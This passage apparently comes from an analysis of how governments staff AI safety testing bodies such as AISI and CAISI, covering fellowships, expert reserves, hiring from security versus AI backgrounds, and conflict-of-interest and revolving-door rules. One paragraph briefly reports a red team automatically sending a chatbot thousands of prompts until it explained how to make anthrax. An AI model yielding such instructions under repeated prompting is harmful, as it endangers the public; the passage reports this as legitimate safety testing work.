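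Horizon launched its own AI Rapid Response Fellowship that month to get experienced people into federal offices quickly. It did not give a number of placements, but even a few fellows could matter, because some agencies with important tasks under the order had only a handful of full-time AI staff, or none.

NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security, directed the personnel office to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of vetted outside experts. The reserve could work well after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, when an agency needs 20 investigators for a month but has no reason to employ them all year. The government has to vet members beforehand, because vetting them during an emergency would take too long. It also needs to know whether they would be available, since a major attack would keep them busy at their own companies.

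NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, offered federal jobs, guest research and collaborations through non-profits. CAISI's teams later stopped hiring, but one of them, Applied Systems, still took researchers through a National Academies programme with two application rounds a year. The programme suits a scientist who studies measurement, but it is not much use to a security engineer who could start next month.

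### Is AI easier to learn than security?

80,000 Hours thinks security people can learn about AI more easily than AI people can learn security, for two main reasons. Most of the AI knowledge that security people need is conceptual, so they can teach it to themselves, and learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of career advisers. Horizon is more even-handed and encourages AI specialists who are willing to learn security quickly.

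Job adverts are somewhat better evidence, because employers bear the consequences of asking for the wrong skills. AISI requires practical security skill for its cyber posts and treats experience of AI as a bonus, so its managers evidently think they can teach recruits about AI. But the adverts don't show how well the people hired did, or how AI specialists would have done in the same jobs.

AISI's red team suggests that the expertise governments need depends on the work. Xander Davies, who leads the team, is a computer scientist. In May, the Times described his colleagues using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. Designing such an attack probably depends more on knowing how models respond to text than on knowing how company networks fail. Knowledge of network failures matters more for building a realistic network.

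AISI could test the claim fairly easily, since it hires both kinds of people. After six months, it could ask recruits from each background to build a small range and to work out from the logs why a model had failed in another one. Experts would mark the results without knowing who had produced them. The groups would have to be similar in general ability and years of work, or the test would show only that AISI had recruited better people from one field. Neither organisation includes such a comparison in its case, so a government would be wise to recruit from both fields and pair newcomers from one with newcomers from the other.

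### Testing a former employer

AISI has drawn its staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including some whose models it tests. A former employee of one of these companies may go easy on old colleagues or be too hard on their rivals, and may still own shares. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to as much as $900 billion, so selling cost him a great deal. A tester who had kept even a small holding would have had a strong financial incentive to favour the company.

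American law is stricter about owning shares in a company than about having worked there. A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. Ethics rules also generally keep employees off cases involving a company they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. But these ethics rules cover only cases with specific parties, so a former OpenAI engineer without shares might be barred from a test of OpenAI's model but still allowed to help set a threshold that applies to every company.

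Conflicts can also arise when people leave. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised for someone in Washington to lead its work with the US government on cyber evaluations, according to the Effective Altruism board. Few people would be better qualified than a government tester, and a tester who hopes to get that job next year has a reason not to make trouble for OpenAI now. Still, there is nothing wrong with a company hiring someone who understands the tests, and it could make them run more smoothly.

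Section 207 of the same title permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government for someone else on a specific case in which they were substantially involved. It doesn't stop them from joining a company involved in that case or advising it behind the scenes. In Britain, civil servants may need permission to join a company they dealt with officially, and their department can impose a waiting period. A long wait protects the tests but makes the government job less attractive, especially to people who plan to stay only two years.

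Contractors present a similar problem on a larger scale. Irregular has done research with AISI and also tests models for OpenAI, so it has reason to keep both satisfied. Section 208 covers government employees but generally not a contractor's staff, so an agency has to put its own requirements into the contract. The agency could ask for a list of the contractor's AI clients and have someone without ties to those clients check the results.

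Defenders of this movement between AI companies and government reply that governments would otherwise have no experts, because only a few companies build frontier models and most people who know the work from the inside have worked for one of them. That is a strong argument against banning such hires, as long as they don't work on cases involving their former employers. A tester who came from Anthropic could still examine models from Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI.

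The argument is weaker for a director. Burns had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a CAISI director recused from decisions about both would have missed much of the centre's most important work. The Commerce Department could have given him a senior technical post instead, so that CAISI could still use his knowledge while colleagues handled those two companies.
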